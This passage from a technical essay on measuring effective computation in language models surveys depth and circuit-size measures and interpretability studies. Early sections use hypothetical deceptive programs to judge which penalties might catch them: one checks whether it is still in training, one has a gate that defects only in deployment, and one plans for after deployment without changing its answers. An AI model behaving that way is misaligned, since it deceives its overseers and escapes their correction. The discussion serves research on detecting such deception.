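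Even a depth measure that varied with the weights would miss computation done in parallel with the longest path. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* gives the example of a circuit of depth 10 containing constant calculations of depth 9 that feed straight into the output. Removing them would not make the circuit shallower, so a depth penalty does not encourage it. Colognese makes the same point about deception, which could run in parallel with the task without lengthening the longest path.

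There are still reasons to care about depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention that, under widely believed conjectures, shallow circuits of reasonable size can't solve some planning problems. A limit on serial work could therefore restrict planning in particular. Penalising depth might also do little harm to performance, because Hubinger cites evidence that language models perform about equally well over a large range of width-to-depth ratios. Hubinger also treats a network's total size as a rough measure of its speed, and a commenter on his post objects that networks of the same depth run at about the same speed however wide they are. The commenter is right if speed means the time to produce an answer on sufficiently parallel hardware, but a wider network still performs more operations.

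### Average and maximum cost

When a measure varies between inputs, a developer has to decide how to combine the results. Colognese distinguishes two ways to do this. Among programs that perform equally well, a maximum speed prior favours the one with the least computation available on any single input, while an average-case speed prior favours the one that uses the least on average over the training inputs.

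Suppose an honest program uses 10 units of computation on each of 90 easy tasks and 50 units on each of 10 hard ones. Its average is (90 × 10 + 10 × 50) / 100 = 14 units, and its maximum is 50. A deceptive program solves the tasks the same way but uses 5 more units on each easy task to check whether it is still in training. Its average is 18.5 units, about 32% higher, but its maximum is still 50. A penalty on the average would therefore put the deceptive program at a disadvantage, while a penalty on the maximum would not.

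A penalty on the maximum matters only where the program is already close to its limit. If the deceptive program did its checking on the hard tasks instead, its maximum would rise to 55 but its average only to 14.5. An average can also hide rare events. A program that spends 5 extra units on one of the hundred tasks raises its average by 0.05 units, or less than 0.4%, which a developer could easily miss in a noisy estimate.

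The maximum can also distinguish programs with the same average. The chain and the tree for parity both have 2.5 active gates on average, but all five of the chain's gates are active on the string 100000, while the tree never has more than four active. Size and depth do not vary with the input, so their maximum and average are equal.

### Activity and effect

An activity-based count includes everything a network does on an input, whereas an effect-based count includes only the parts that influence the output. Suppose the chain of gates in the parity example had an extra AND gate that takes the first two bits as input and whose output is unconnected. An activity-based count would include this gate whenever both bits are 1, but an effect-based count never would, because removing the gate doesn't change the network's output.

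The implications for deception come from analysis rather than experiment. While solving a training task, a program might make plans for after its deployment without letting them influence its answer. Ablating the planning would leave the answer unchanged, so an effect-based count would miss it. A program might also have an aim of its own, work out that it should behave well for now, and choose its answer for that reason. Without this reasoning it would probably answer differently, so an effect-based count would include the reasoning.

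A check that always has the same result during training falls between these cases. *Training Trace Priors and Speed Priors* describes the simplest version, in which the decision to defect is a gate that always outputs False in training and True in deployment. Replacing the gate's output with its average over the training inputs changes nothing on those inputs, because the average is also False. The gate is also inactive in training, though an activity-based count would include any calculations leading up to it that are active. The post considers penalising any gate whose output stays constant throughout training, which would target the check itself whether or not it made the circuit deeper.

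Activity is also a flawed measure, because a 0 can carry as much information as a 1. In the parity chain, changing the first gate could invert the four intermediate results, and changing the last gate could correct for this. The circuit would still have five gates and do the same work, but the number of active gates would fall from five to one on the string 100000 and rise from none to four on 000000. The average over all 64 strings would remain 2.5, but if strings like 100000 were common in training, inverting the results would lower the measured activity without saving any computation.

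To serve as a training penalty, a measure of effective computation would have to satisfy at least the following conditions:

- It can differ between two settings of the same network's weights, even when their outputs agree.
- It applies to individual inputs, so that developers can choose between an average and a maximum.
- It includes parallel work as well as the longest path.
- It does not fall merely because a program encodes its results differently or replaces a calculation with an enormous table.
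- Its definition specifies which operations count and what makes a component active or influential.
- Developers can estimate it cheaply enough to do so repeatedly during training.
- If the purpose is to select against deception, it also includes reasoning that leaves the training outputs unchanged.

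## Measuring how many layers a prediction needs

In a large language model, depth is easier to estimate than most other counts of computation, because researchers can inspect the residual stream after every layer. A network's effective depth is the number of layers it needs before its prediction meets a stated criterion for being essentially formed. Unlike the bounds on opaque serial depth, effective depth can change when the network's weights change.

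*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) brings together most of the methods that later studies use. Its experiments are mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. Most of the measurements come from just ten problems in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems.

### What each layer adds

Let h_l be the residual stream that enters layer l, and let c_l be the vector that the layer adds to it, so that

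h_(l+1) = h_l + c_l.

The relative size of the layer's contribution is |c_l| / |h_l|, the length of the added vector divided by the length of the vector already there. A high value means that the layer changes the residual stream a lot. The cosine similarity

cos(c_l, h_l) = (c_l · h_l) / (|c_l| × |h_l|)

compares the directions of the two vectors and runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, (3, 4), and so has length 5. A layer that adds (0.6, 0.8) makes a contribution of relative size 0.2 with a cosine of 1, and it strengthens what is already there. Adding (−0.6, −0.8) gives a cosine of −1 and erases some of it. Adding (0.8, −0.6) gives a cosine of 0, because the layer writes something new at right angles to the existing vector. Real layers may do several of these things at once. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that when a layer writes something new while also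 strengthening or erasing old features, the cosine does not reveal the new part.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size of the contributions stays fairly steady through the first half of the network, drops sharply around the middle, and rises again in the last few layers. The cosine changes sign at about the same place. Much of the first half tends to erase what is in the residual stream, while the second half strengthens it.

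The relative size of each layer's contribution would decline somewhat with depth even if every layer did the same amount of work. If each layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything before it, the residual stream has length √l after l layers (ignoring the vector it starts with). The next layer's relative contribution is then 1/√l, or 0.5 after 4 layers and 0.125 after 64. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but weight decay discourages this. A low reading near the top of a network is therefore weak evidence on its own that the later layers do less work. The sudden drop in the middle is more informative, because equal work across layers would produce a gradual decline.

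The similarity between successive states of the residual stream is even easier to misread. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use the term "effective depth" for something else, roughly the number of distinct states that the residual stream passes through. If ρ(k) is the average similarity of states k layers apart, on a scale from 0 to 1, their formula for a network of L layers is

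D = L / (1 + 2 × Σ (1 − k/L) × ρ(k)),

where the sum runs from k = 1 to L − 1. The result is L if the states have nothing in common and 1 if they are all alike. But each state contains everything that earlier layers added, so a network whose layers add completely unrelated vectors scores only 2L/(L + 1), which is less than 2 at any depth. The 32-layer model OLMo-2-7B scores about 1.2, and so does the same architecture with random weights. Scores this low are mostly a consequence of adding vectors to a running total, and they do not show that a network leaves most of its layers unused.

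### Skipping a layer

An intervention gives more direct evidence of whether a layer matters. Csordás and colleagues first run the network normally. They then run it again without layer s, by passing h_s straight on to layer s + 1, and measure how much each later layer l changes what it adds:

|c_l − c′_l| / |c_l|,

where c′_l is the contribution in the second run. A reading near 0 means that layer l does much the same thing without layer s, and a reading near 1 means that its contribution changes by about as much as its own length. Csordás and colleagues report the maximum over all tokens and prompts, in case some late layers matter only on rare occasions. A low reading thus means that no token in the sample showed a large effect, whereas a single unusual token can produce a high one.

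They also measure the change in the output probabilities, |y − y′|. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the network has little effect on what the layers above it add, but it affects the prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer does. The later layers therefore seem to do important work on the current token without building much on one another.

A variant of the experiment skips the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measures the effect on the tokens after it. In the example network that continued K R T K, skipping the first layer at the earlier positions would spoil the prediction, because the position of R would no longer carry the information "preceded by K". A large effect means that predictions at later positions depend on what the layer computed at earlier ones.

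The second half of Llama's layers had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from some special layers at the very top. Some decline towards the top is inevitable, because the last layer has no layer above it to carry its result to another position, but this doesn't explain why the effect fades halfway up, with dozens of layers remaining. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mostly refines the prediction for the current token and computes few intermediate results for later use.

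### Reading the prediction early

The logit lens applies the network's final output map to the residual stream after an intermediate layer, as if the remaining layers added nothing. This gives a probability p_l(v) for each token v in the vocabulary, which researchers compare with the final probability p(v). One comparison is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, commonly written as

Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / p_l(v)),

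where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is 0 when the two distributions agree and grows as the early one misses tokens that the final one considers likely. The other comparison is top-5 overlap, the share of the five likeliest final tokens that are also among the five likeliest at layer l.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the divergence starts to fall and the overlap starts to rise at roughly the point where the effects of skipping layers fade. A low divergence or a high overlap means the prediction is already close to its final form. A high divergence or a low overlap is ambiguous, because the network may not have computed the answer yet, or may hold it in a form that the output map cannot yet decode. Another method, the tuned lens, addresses this ambiguity by training a small correction for each layer, but the correction estimates what the prediction will become. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues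 (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, preferred the logit lens because they wanted to know how close each layer already was to a readable answer.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a network solves a problem in stages within one forward pass, each stage depends on the result of the one before, so later stages should happen in later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested for this with residual erasure. They replaced one token's residual vector after layer l with that layer's average vector over many examples, and recorded the largest change in the probabilities for the answer. A large change means that the rest of the network still uses information from that position. A small change means that the network has already moved the information elsewhere or never used it.

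A network that computes a sum such as (3 + 4) × 5 − 2 in stages should need the 2 in later layers than the 3 and the 4. In the arithmetic example that Csordás and colleagues present for Llama 3.1 8B, all the tokens mattered until about the middle of the network, and those for later steps did not matter for longer than those for earlier steps. The pattern was the same in the 70B model. Results on a question that required combining two facts were less clear, although the second half of the network again seemed to contribute little.

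To compare many problems, they condensed the skipping results into a depth score,

d = Σ l × e_l / Σ e_l,

where e_l is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. The score rises when the important layers lie higher in the network. It hardly changed between difficulty levels in MATH, a set of competition problems, or between questions in MQuAKE that required different numbers of facts. There were 20 examples for each level, enough to reveal a large shift but perhaps not one of a few layers. Nor can the score register every increase in work. If a hard problem doubled the effect of every layer, d would stay the same.

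Csordás and colleagues also asked what larger models do with their extra layers. They trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48 layers, from those of the 28-layer 1.5B model. Each layer of the larger model was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one. The larger model therefore appears to do the same kind of computation in smaller steps, although this comparison covers only one pair of models.

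Layers that make only small changes can still be useful. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) cites nine studies which conclude that many layers in language models are redundant or make only incremental changes. It also describes a regime in which layers follow a smooth path towards the answer, so extra layers reduce the error by making each step smaller. This would fit with another result from Csordás and colleagues, who found that among 132 open models, deeper ones performed better even after allowing for width.

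Qwen 3 32B is an exception to the pattern, as it seems to use all its layers. Its early layers gather information without building much on each other, and from around layer 40 it starts to combine information from different positions. Small models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic also used more depth for later steps, most clearly in an architecture that reuses the same layers. This evidence comes from inspecting four examples by hand, but it suggests that transformers can learn to work in stages. Further training (finetuning) of an existing 3B Llama model on arithmetic had only a marginal effect.

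### Turning the curves into a number

The curves in the Llama study show where a change happens but don't say exactly which layer to call the effective depth. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, chose three thresholds:

- The cosine criterion picks the layer where the average similarity changes from negative to positive, so that contributions start to strengthen the residual stream rather than erase it.
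- The divergence criterion picks the layer where the logit lens divergence falls below half its maximum.
- The overlap criterion picks the first layer where the average top-5 overlap exceeds 0.3, which means 1.5 tokens out of five.

On HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, the 48-layer Qwen2.5-14B has an effective depth of 27, 40 and 45 by these criteria respectively. Hu and colleagues number the layers from 0, so these are 58%, 85% and 96% of the network. The criteria detect different events, which need not happen in the same layer, so saying that a model "uses 58% of its depth" means little without the criterion.

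The table gives their results on GSM8K. The models marked "R1" are versions of Qwen trained on long written reasoning from another model, DeepSeek-R1.

| Model | Layers | Cosine | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28 | 16 | 22 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 28 | 20 | 22 | 23 |
| R1 1.5B | 28 | 16 | 1 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 11 | 23 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28 | 20 | 25 | 26 |
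| R1 7B | 28 | 16 | 24 | 25 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 30 | 40 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 48 | 32 | 41 | 45 |
| R1 14B | 48 | 30 | 39 | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 46 | 57 | 59 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64 | 46 | 58 | 60 |
| R1 32B | 64 | 42 | 55 | 58 |

The three 7B models have the same architecture, yet by the cosine criterion the Math version finishes constructing its features at layer 11 and the Instruct version at layer 20. The other two criteria put these models only two layers apart, and on HellaSwag even the cosine criterion gives 16 and 17. The nine-layer gap may have arisen because the cosine curve runs close to zero over several layers, so that a small shift moves the point where it changes sign a long way.

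The reading of 1 for R1 1.5B is even stranger, because by the same criterion the model scores 20 on HellaSwag and 24 on problems from AIME24, a high-school maths contest. The threshold could produce such a result. Suppose the divergence starts at 20 in one network and 12 in another, then stays at 8 in both until layer 22, where it falls to almost nothing. Half the maximum is 10 in the first network and 6 in the second, so the first scores 1 and the second scores 22, although they differ only in their starting divergence. Hu and colleagues warn that their measures, particularly the two based on the logit lens, are simple and somewhat unstable.

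They conclude from the full set of results that effective depth stays at about the same fraction of the network as models grow, and that it does not increase with training on long reasoning or with the difficulty of the task. The evidence for the stable fraction is the weakest. On GSM8K, the cosine readings for the four models without instruction or R1 training are 61%, 43%, 65% and 73% of the network, in order of size. The two smallest are also specialised maths models, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from that of training.

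The 14B base model's cosine reading rises from 27 on HellaSwag to 30 on both GSM8K and AIME24, while its overlap reading is 45 on all three. Neither reading increases much with task difficulty, but a small increase could easily go unnoticed. The tasks also differ in language and length, and a long written solution can split a hard problem into steps that are individually easy.

### Puzzles with a known number of steps

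To avoid these problems, Curth and colleagues used family-relation puzzles such as "Anna has a son called Paul, Paul has a sister named Maria, therefore Maria is Anna's …". The answer, "daughter", requires combining two relations, or hops. Their puzzles had 2 to 10 hops and no distracting facts. Every answer was a single token, so the model had to work it out within one forward pass, without writing out intermediate steps.

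In the pretrained models, the logit lens produced readable family relations from about two thirds of the way through the layers. In some of the larger ones, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on easy puzzles began to rise several layers earlier than accuracy on hard ones. Most of the smaller models showed no such difference, but they were also poor at the puzzles.

The last layers sometimes made the answer worse. On 10-hop puzzles, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but only 10% at the final layer, perhaps partly because the prompts did not use the model's expected format. An effective depth based on closeness to the final prediction would include these harmful layers.

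To find out where the models combined information, Curth and colleagues used causal patching, a form of interchange intervention. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", which changed the model's answer. They then ran the altered story with the residual vector at one position and layer taken from the original run. Let Δ be the original answer's lead over the new answer, measured in the network's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. The recovery score is

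R = max(0, (Δ_patched − Δ_altered) / (Δ_original − Δ_altered)).

If the lead is 4 in the original run, −2 in the altered run and 1 after patching, then R = (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch has recovered half the difference. High recovery at the changed word means either that the information has not yet moved to other positions or that the final position will read it directly from the changed word. High recovery at the final position means the information has already reached it. Between these stages, recovery can be low at both positions while the network passes the information through other tokens.

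In most of the pretrained models, information left the changed word earlier when the story was longer, so the models combined relations over more layers. It also reached the final position earlier in stories that originally contained only brothers and sisters, but this effect disappeared with a wider range of relations. Curth and colleagues call the evidence for adaptive depth in pretrained models limited, and they had at most 30 stories for each combination of model and story length.

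The evidence became clearer when Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the puzzles. In some runs they updated all the weights, and in others they used LoRA, which left the original weights unchanged and trained small matrices added only to the attention blocks. Either way, patching showed that the models used more layers to combine information in longer stories. The logit lens showed a difference only in the fully finetuned models, where correct answers to harder puzzles emerged in later layers. But these models lost their general language ability and did worse on puzzles of 11 to 15 hops, which the LoRA models could still solve. The researchers suggest that a model that already needs all its layers for the puzzle lengths seen in training has none left for longer puzzles.

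### Why the studies disagree

Curth and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement with Hu and colleagues to averaging over tokens. If a harder problem makes five of an answer's 100 tokens need ten more layers each, the average rises by only half a layer. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) show how much tokens in one answer can vary in the number of layers they need. In an example from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model with 36 layers, the predictions for words such as "and" and "is" settled in early layers, while those for tokens after "+" or "=" settled in late layers. The prediction for the answer token tended to settle earlier once that token had appeared in the text.

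Average depth can differ between two collections of text simply because they contain different mixes of tokens. *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade As Depth Specialization* (2026) found that apparent differences between corpora came from the proportion of whitespace tokens the model had to predict. When these tokens were excluded, the differences in its main comparisons reversed. The remedy is to compare the same types of token, or at least report each type separately. The family puzzles avoid the problem because the model always predicts a relation after the same kind of sentence.

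Both groups could be right about what they measured. A large network may need a few extra layers to combine ten relations in one step and still show no change in average depth when it writes a long solution to a contest problem. But the finetuning results contradict the stronger claim that transformers always process a task at a fixed depth.

### Reasoning models and agents

The R1 models in the table, which are trained to reason at length, write more tokens but show no sign of using more layers for each one. At 14B and 32B, the R1 model's effective depth is no greater than the base model's by any of the three criteria, and at 32B it is one to four layers smaller.

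Cui and Luo (2026) later found a similar result in *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, applying the same criteria to two versions of the 48-layer Qwen3-30B, one of them trained for extended thinking. Across three kinds of task, the measured depths of the two versions never differed by more than one layer. Finetuning for a particular kind of work also seems to make little difference. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026), models specialised for reading tables had much the same effective depth, by the overlap criterion, as the models they came from.

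Chen and colleagues compared different answers from the same model. For each token, they found the first layer at which the logit lens distribution came within a set distance of the final one. They counted the token as "deep-thinking" if that layer was in roughly the last 15% of the layers. The rule ignores any later movement, so a prediction that comes close at layer 10, drifts away and returns at layer 33 counts as settled at layer 10. Answers with a larger share of deep-thinking tokens were usually more accurate, with an average correlation of 0.69 over eight model variants and four benchmarks. The average correlation between the number of tokens and accuracy was −0.59.

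These correlations look stronger than they are, because Chen and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups and correlated the group averages. The sign also varies, and the correlation was −0.66 for Qwen3-30B-Thinking on the 2024 AIME problems. Answers with more late-settling tokens may contain more actual calculation, which would explain the link with accuracy. The correlations don't show that training a model to reason makes it use more layers per token.

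Cui and Luo report one case in which depth does seem to increase. They studied models acting as agents, which use tools to carry out a task over several turns. In the first turn, skipping a layer had mostly local effects, but by the fourth turn the effects reached much more of the network. The pattern held for other samples of tasks and when Qwen3 processed text written by another model.

But the context also grows with every turn, and the measure takes a maximum over positions. If each position independently had a 1% chance of a large effect, the chance of finding at least one would be 63% with 100 positions and over 99.9% with 1,000. Longer text could therefore produce the same pattern without any change in how the model processes a typical token. Repeating the experiment with contexts of equal length would help show whether length explains the pattern.

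### Comparing two networks

To judge which of two networks with the same architecture runs the shallower program, a developer needs at least to compare their predictions on the same texts, at the same positions and by the same criterion. Even then, relying on one criterion can mislead her. When Cui and Luo measured GLM-4.5-Air on research tasks and on code, its cosine reading rose by 21 layers, from 13 to 34, while its divergence reading rose by only one, from 31 to 32. A 21-layer difference between two networks on a single measure may therefore be little evidence of a difference between their programs.

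Another weakness of logit lens readings is that they depend on how a network represents its answer, which training can change. A network might compute the answer by layer 10 but keep it in a direction that the output map can't read until the last layer, so it would look deep by both logit lens criteria. Another network could do the same amount of computation but make its answer readable early. Curth and colleagues found that similar architectures became readable at markedly different depths, and they suspect that differences in training caused this. A claim about where the computation happens therefore needs support from an intervention such as skipping, erasure or patching.

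A good comparison of effective depth can show at most that one network reaches its prediction in fewer successive layers than another on the inputs tested. The remaining layers may still matter, since skipping a late layer in Llama 3.1 70B still changed the current prediction. The network with the smaller effective depth may also do just as much work in total, because depth does not count work done in parallel.

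The fully finetuned versions of GPT-2-large come closest to supporting such a claim about how depth use differs between sets of weights. They have the same architecture as the pretrained model and were given the same kind of puzzles, and both methods showed a change. The logit lens showed that relations became readable earlier, while patching showed that the network used many more of its layers to combine information. Because the two methods describe different things, we can't simply say that the network became shallower or deeper. The gap between 1 and 22 in the 1.5B models has no such support from a second method, because the overlap criterion gives all three models a depth of 23.

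## Finding the smallest set of components that does a task

Unlike effective depth, a count of the components in a circuit includes work done in parallel. We knew the circuit in the example network because we had assumed the program, but in a real network a researcher has to search for it, and the size of the circuit she finds depends on choices she makes before the search.

### From a task to a circuit

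Suppose she wants to know how many components a language model needs for the task on which Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 with Pythia, where a sentence names John and Mary, then repeats John, and the model should continue with "Mary". Researchers call this task indirect-object identification. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write a set of prompts that represent the task.
2. Decide which components to count, such as attention heads, feed-forward blocks, single neurons or the connections between components.
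3. Choose the values that will replace activations during the test.
4. Choose a score, such as the share of prompts on which the model prefers "Mary" to "John".
5. Set a threshold that the score must exceed.
6. Search for the smallest set of components that passes.

The choice of component can greatly change the count. GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, but *Beyond Patching* (2026) puts the number of connections between the model's heads, feed-forward blocks and residual stream at around 10,000. In each of these connections, called edges, one component reads what another has written to the residual stream.

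The choice of replacement value matters just as much. Suppose a head adds the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt. Replacing its output with zero removes something that later layers rely on, while replacing it with its average changes nothing, so the head belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not under mean ablation. The average seems better for measuring effective computation, since the program could have stored this vector as a constant. But no choice is right for every purpose, and *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, warns that the choice can reverse the ranking of discovery methods. The toolkit reports several checks instead of a single score.

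A third option is to take the replacement from a contrasting prompt, but the result then depends on which prompt is used. In one common task, the model reads the year something began and has to complete the later year when it ended. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the circuit for this task can change substantially depending on whether the contrasting year ends in 01 or 00.

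Ablation also changes how the rest of the network behaves. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that later components partly compensate for ablated attention heads, by an amount that varies with the input. A head that contributes on every normal run can therefore look unnecessary because another head takes over when it is removed. The smallest set sufficient for a task may thus leave out components that the network normally uses.

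Because the threshold applies to an average over prompts, a subnetwork can exceed 90% and still fail on one kind of prompt. Researchers therefore also test subnetworks adversarially, as the next section describes.

### Automated circuit discovery

Researchers found the first circuits by hand, ablating components and tracing the effects back from the output. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated much of this work with an algorithm called ACDC. It runs the network on a normal prompt and on a corrupted one that lacks the information needed for the task. It then replaces the value passing along one edge with the value from the corrupted run, and removes the edge if the output hardly changes. ACDC repeats this test edge by edge until only those with a noticeable effect remain.

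Testing 10,000 edges this way takes at least 10,000 forward passes. Edge attribution patching replaces the tests with an estimate,

effect ≈ (a_corrupted − a_normal) · g,

where a is the value passing along the edge and g is the gradient of the score, meaning the rate at which the score changes as that value changes. Because one backward pass through the network gives the gradients for all edges together, the cost falls to a small, fixed number of passes.

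The estimate treats the score as a straight line, so it can be badly wrong where the score levels off. Suppose the score equals a value a when a is at most 1, and stays at 1 when a is higher. If corruption changes a from 3 to 0, the score falls from 1 to 0. But the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero, and the search might discard an edge that the task needs. A later version averages the gradient over points between the two values. Here the average is 1/3, and multiplying it by the change of −3 gives the correct effect of −1.

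*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) acknowledges that even perfect estimates for single components would not guarantee a good circuit. Two heads that duplicate each other would both look unnecessary when tested separately. ACDC can avoid this mistake because it removes edges one after another, so it tests the second head with the first already gone.

Some methods use no interventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes one that traces the flow of information in a single forward pass, about 100 times faster than ACDC and without contrasting prompts. Such a method may include components whose removal would make no difference. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) compared patching with direct logit attribution, which scores a component by what its output adds directly to the answer's score. In transformers that search for mathematical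 formulas to fit data, direct attribution consistently gave larger circuits. The paper describes its cut-off as arbitrary and says that other thresholds could give markedly different circuit sizes.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show how much the results can vary even with one method and one task. They applied ACDC to five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to copy a sequence, for example by predicting D after reading A B C D and later A B C. The researchers drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a mixed sample as a control. Three extractions for each combination of model and sample produced 75 circuits.

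The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. This does not necessarily mean that copying rare tokens takes more computation, because edges found in only one band's circuit also improved performance on the other bands. In every model above 70 million weights, the edges shared by most bands were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated extractions from the same band also produced different circuits. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the models copy all the tokens in the same way, and that ACDC picks from many interchangeable circuits. When a network has redundant routes, ACDC has to keep one of them, and small differences between samples can determine which.

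To check whether their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. The circuits in these models differed in function as well as structure. This makes the negative result for Pythia more convincing, although the tests could easily have missed an advantage of a percentage point or so.

Having several circuits for the same task is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which components do the task. It matters less for counting components, because all the smallest circuits are the same size. But a single run of ACDC may not find one of the smallest, so a difference in circuit size between two runs is weak evidence that two programs differ. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the edges that appear in most runs.

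Researchers often test a circuit by keeping all of a head's outgoing edges, even if the search selected only one of them. In the Pythia experiments, this raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. The accuracy reported for a small circuit may therefore depend on many edges that were left out of its edge count.

### Testing every set

When the number of candidate sets is small enough, a researcher can simply test them all. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, a preprint, did this for recurrent networks and for six language models. Their test is an interchange intervention on a set S of components, which carries their activations over from one input, the donor, to a run on another, the base. The success rate μ_S is the probability that the network then gives the answer that the donor input calls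 for. The circuit size at a threshold τ is

M_τ = min { |S| : μ_S > τ },

the number of components in the smallest set whose success rate exceeds τ. If the best single component succeeds 40% of the time and the best pair 93%, the circuit size is 2 at a threshold of 0.9 but at least 3 at 0.95.

The 30 recurrent networks had six hidden units each and read six bits one at a time, keeping track of the parity so far. They were trained from different random starts, and all reached 100% accuracy. In each test, a network read the first three bits of a base input, some of its hidden units took the values they would have had after the first three bits of a donor input, and the network then read the last three bits. Suppose the base input begins with 100, the donor with 110, and both continue with 010. The base input has even parity and the donor has odd parity, so the intervention succeeds if the network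 answers "odd".

With six units there are only 64 possible sets, and He and colleagues calculated the success rate of every one. At a threshold of 0.9, ten networks had a circuit size of 2, nineteen had 3 and one had 4. The threshold is less strict than it looks because half of the donor prefixes have the same parity as the base prefix, so replacing nothing succeeds about half the time. A set could reach 0.9 while failing in a fifth of the cases where the parities differ.

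For the language models, the task was indirect-object identification. The base and donor prompts differed only in which of two names appeared twice, so they always had different correct answers. He and colleagues replaced the outputs of attention heads at the last token and counted a success when the model gave the donor's answer a higher probability than the base prompt's answer. They selected the 14 heads with the largest individual effects in each model and tested all 16,384 subsets on 2,048 pairs of prompts. They also tested each of the 144 heads alone and every pair of them, in case the selection had missed a smaller circuit.

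One of the six models was OpenAI's GPT-2 small. The other five came from a Stanford project that trained the same architecture with one recipe and five random seeds.

| Model | Task accuracy | Best single head | Best pair | Best three | Size at 0.9 | Size at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |
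| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 |

At the lower threshold, GPT-2 small needs three heads and the other models need two. These sizes are exact over all 144 heads for the prompts tested, but GPT-2 small's size of four at the higher threshold is exact only among the 14 selected heads. Each of the five Stanford models has just one pair that passes 0.9, so requiring the smallest set can sometimes settle which circuit to report. It didn't in one recurrent network partway through training, where three different sets of at most three units passed.

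The difference between GPT-2 small and the other five models cannot be attributed to the random seed alone, because OpenAI trained its model separately and the Stanford models scale their attention scores slightly differently. Comparing the five Stanford models with each other is cleaner. Their smallest sets are all the same size at 0.9, but two of the models need an extra head at 0.95.

Circuit size can be very sensitive to small changes in the threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.91 would change the circuit size of three of the six models, because their best sets only just pass. Further training can also change the size. In the model with seed 21, the best pair of heads had a success rate of 0.958 after 200,000 training steps, between 0.937 and 0.944 at the next three checkpoints, and 0.963 at the end. At a threshold of 0.95, its circuit size therefore went from 2 to 3 and back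 to 2, while accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%. A developer who saw only the sizes might think the program had changed a good deal. The success rates for each size are a more stable measure.

### Showing that a circuit is small, or that no smaller one exists

Testing every set on every prompt is impossible for larger models, so researchers usually estimate a set's success rate on a sample of prompts and check whether the estimate exceeds the threshold. He et al. tested how often this leads to false claims by placing the threshold half a percentage point above the true success rate of the best set. The estimate wrongly exceeded the threshold 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. This is mostly sampling error. For example, a set that succeeds on 89.5% of all prompts will exceed a 90% threshold in about 39% of 100-prompt samples.

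He and colleagues offer a test that keeps the probability of a false claim below a chosen limit α, however long it runs. To show that at most k components suffice, one needs to find only one set that passes. The average number of interventions required is at least about

2τ(1 − τ) × ln(1/α) / Δ²

where Δ is the small gap between the best set's success rate and the threshold. For a threshold of 0.9 and α = 0.05, a gap of 0.05 requires at least 216 interventions and a gap of 0.005 about 21,600. The actual test needs more, with a median of 391 for the seed 81 model, whose best pair reaches 0.975, and 93,916 for GPT-2 small, whose best three heads reach 0.905.

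The number of interventions needed grows slowly with the number of candidate sets. For each set, the test calculates how strongly the results favour a success rate above the threshold, then averages this evidence over all the sets. The test establishes the claim once the average reaches 1/α, which is 20 for α = 0.05. With the 470 candidates for GPT-2 small, the evidence for a single good set may have to reach 470 × 20 = 9,400. But evidence for a good set grows exponentially with the number of interventions, so reaching 9,400 takes only about three times as many as reaching 20. The more obvious method of multiplying the evidence for all the sets would have needed 73 times as many interventions as averaging.

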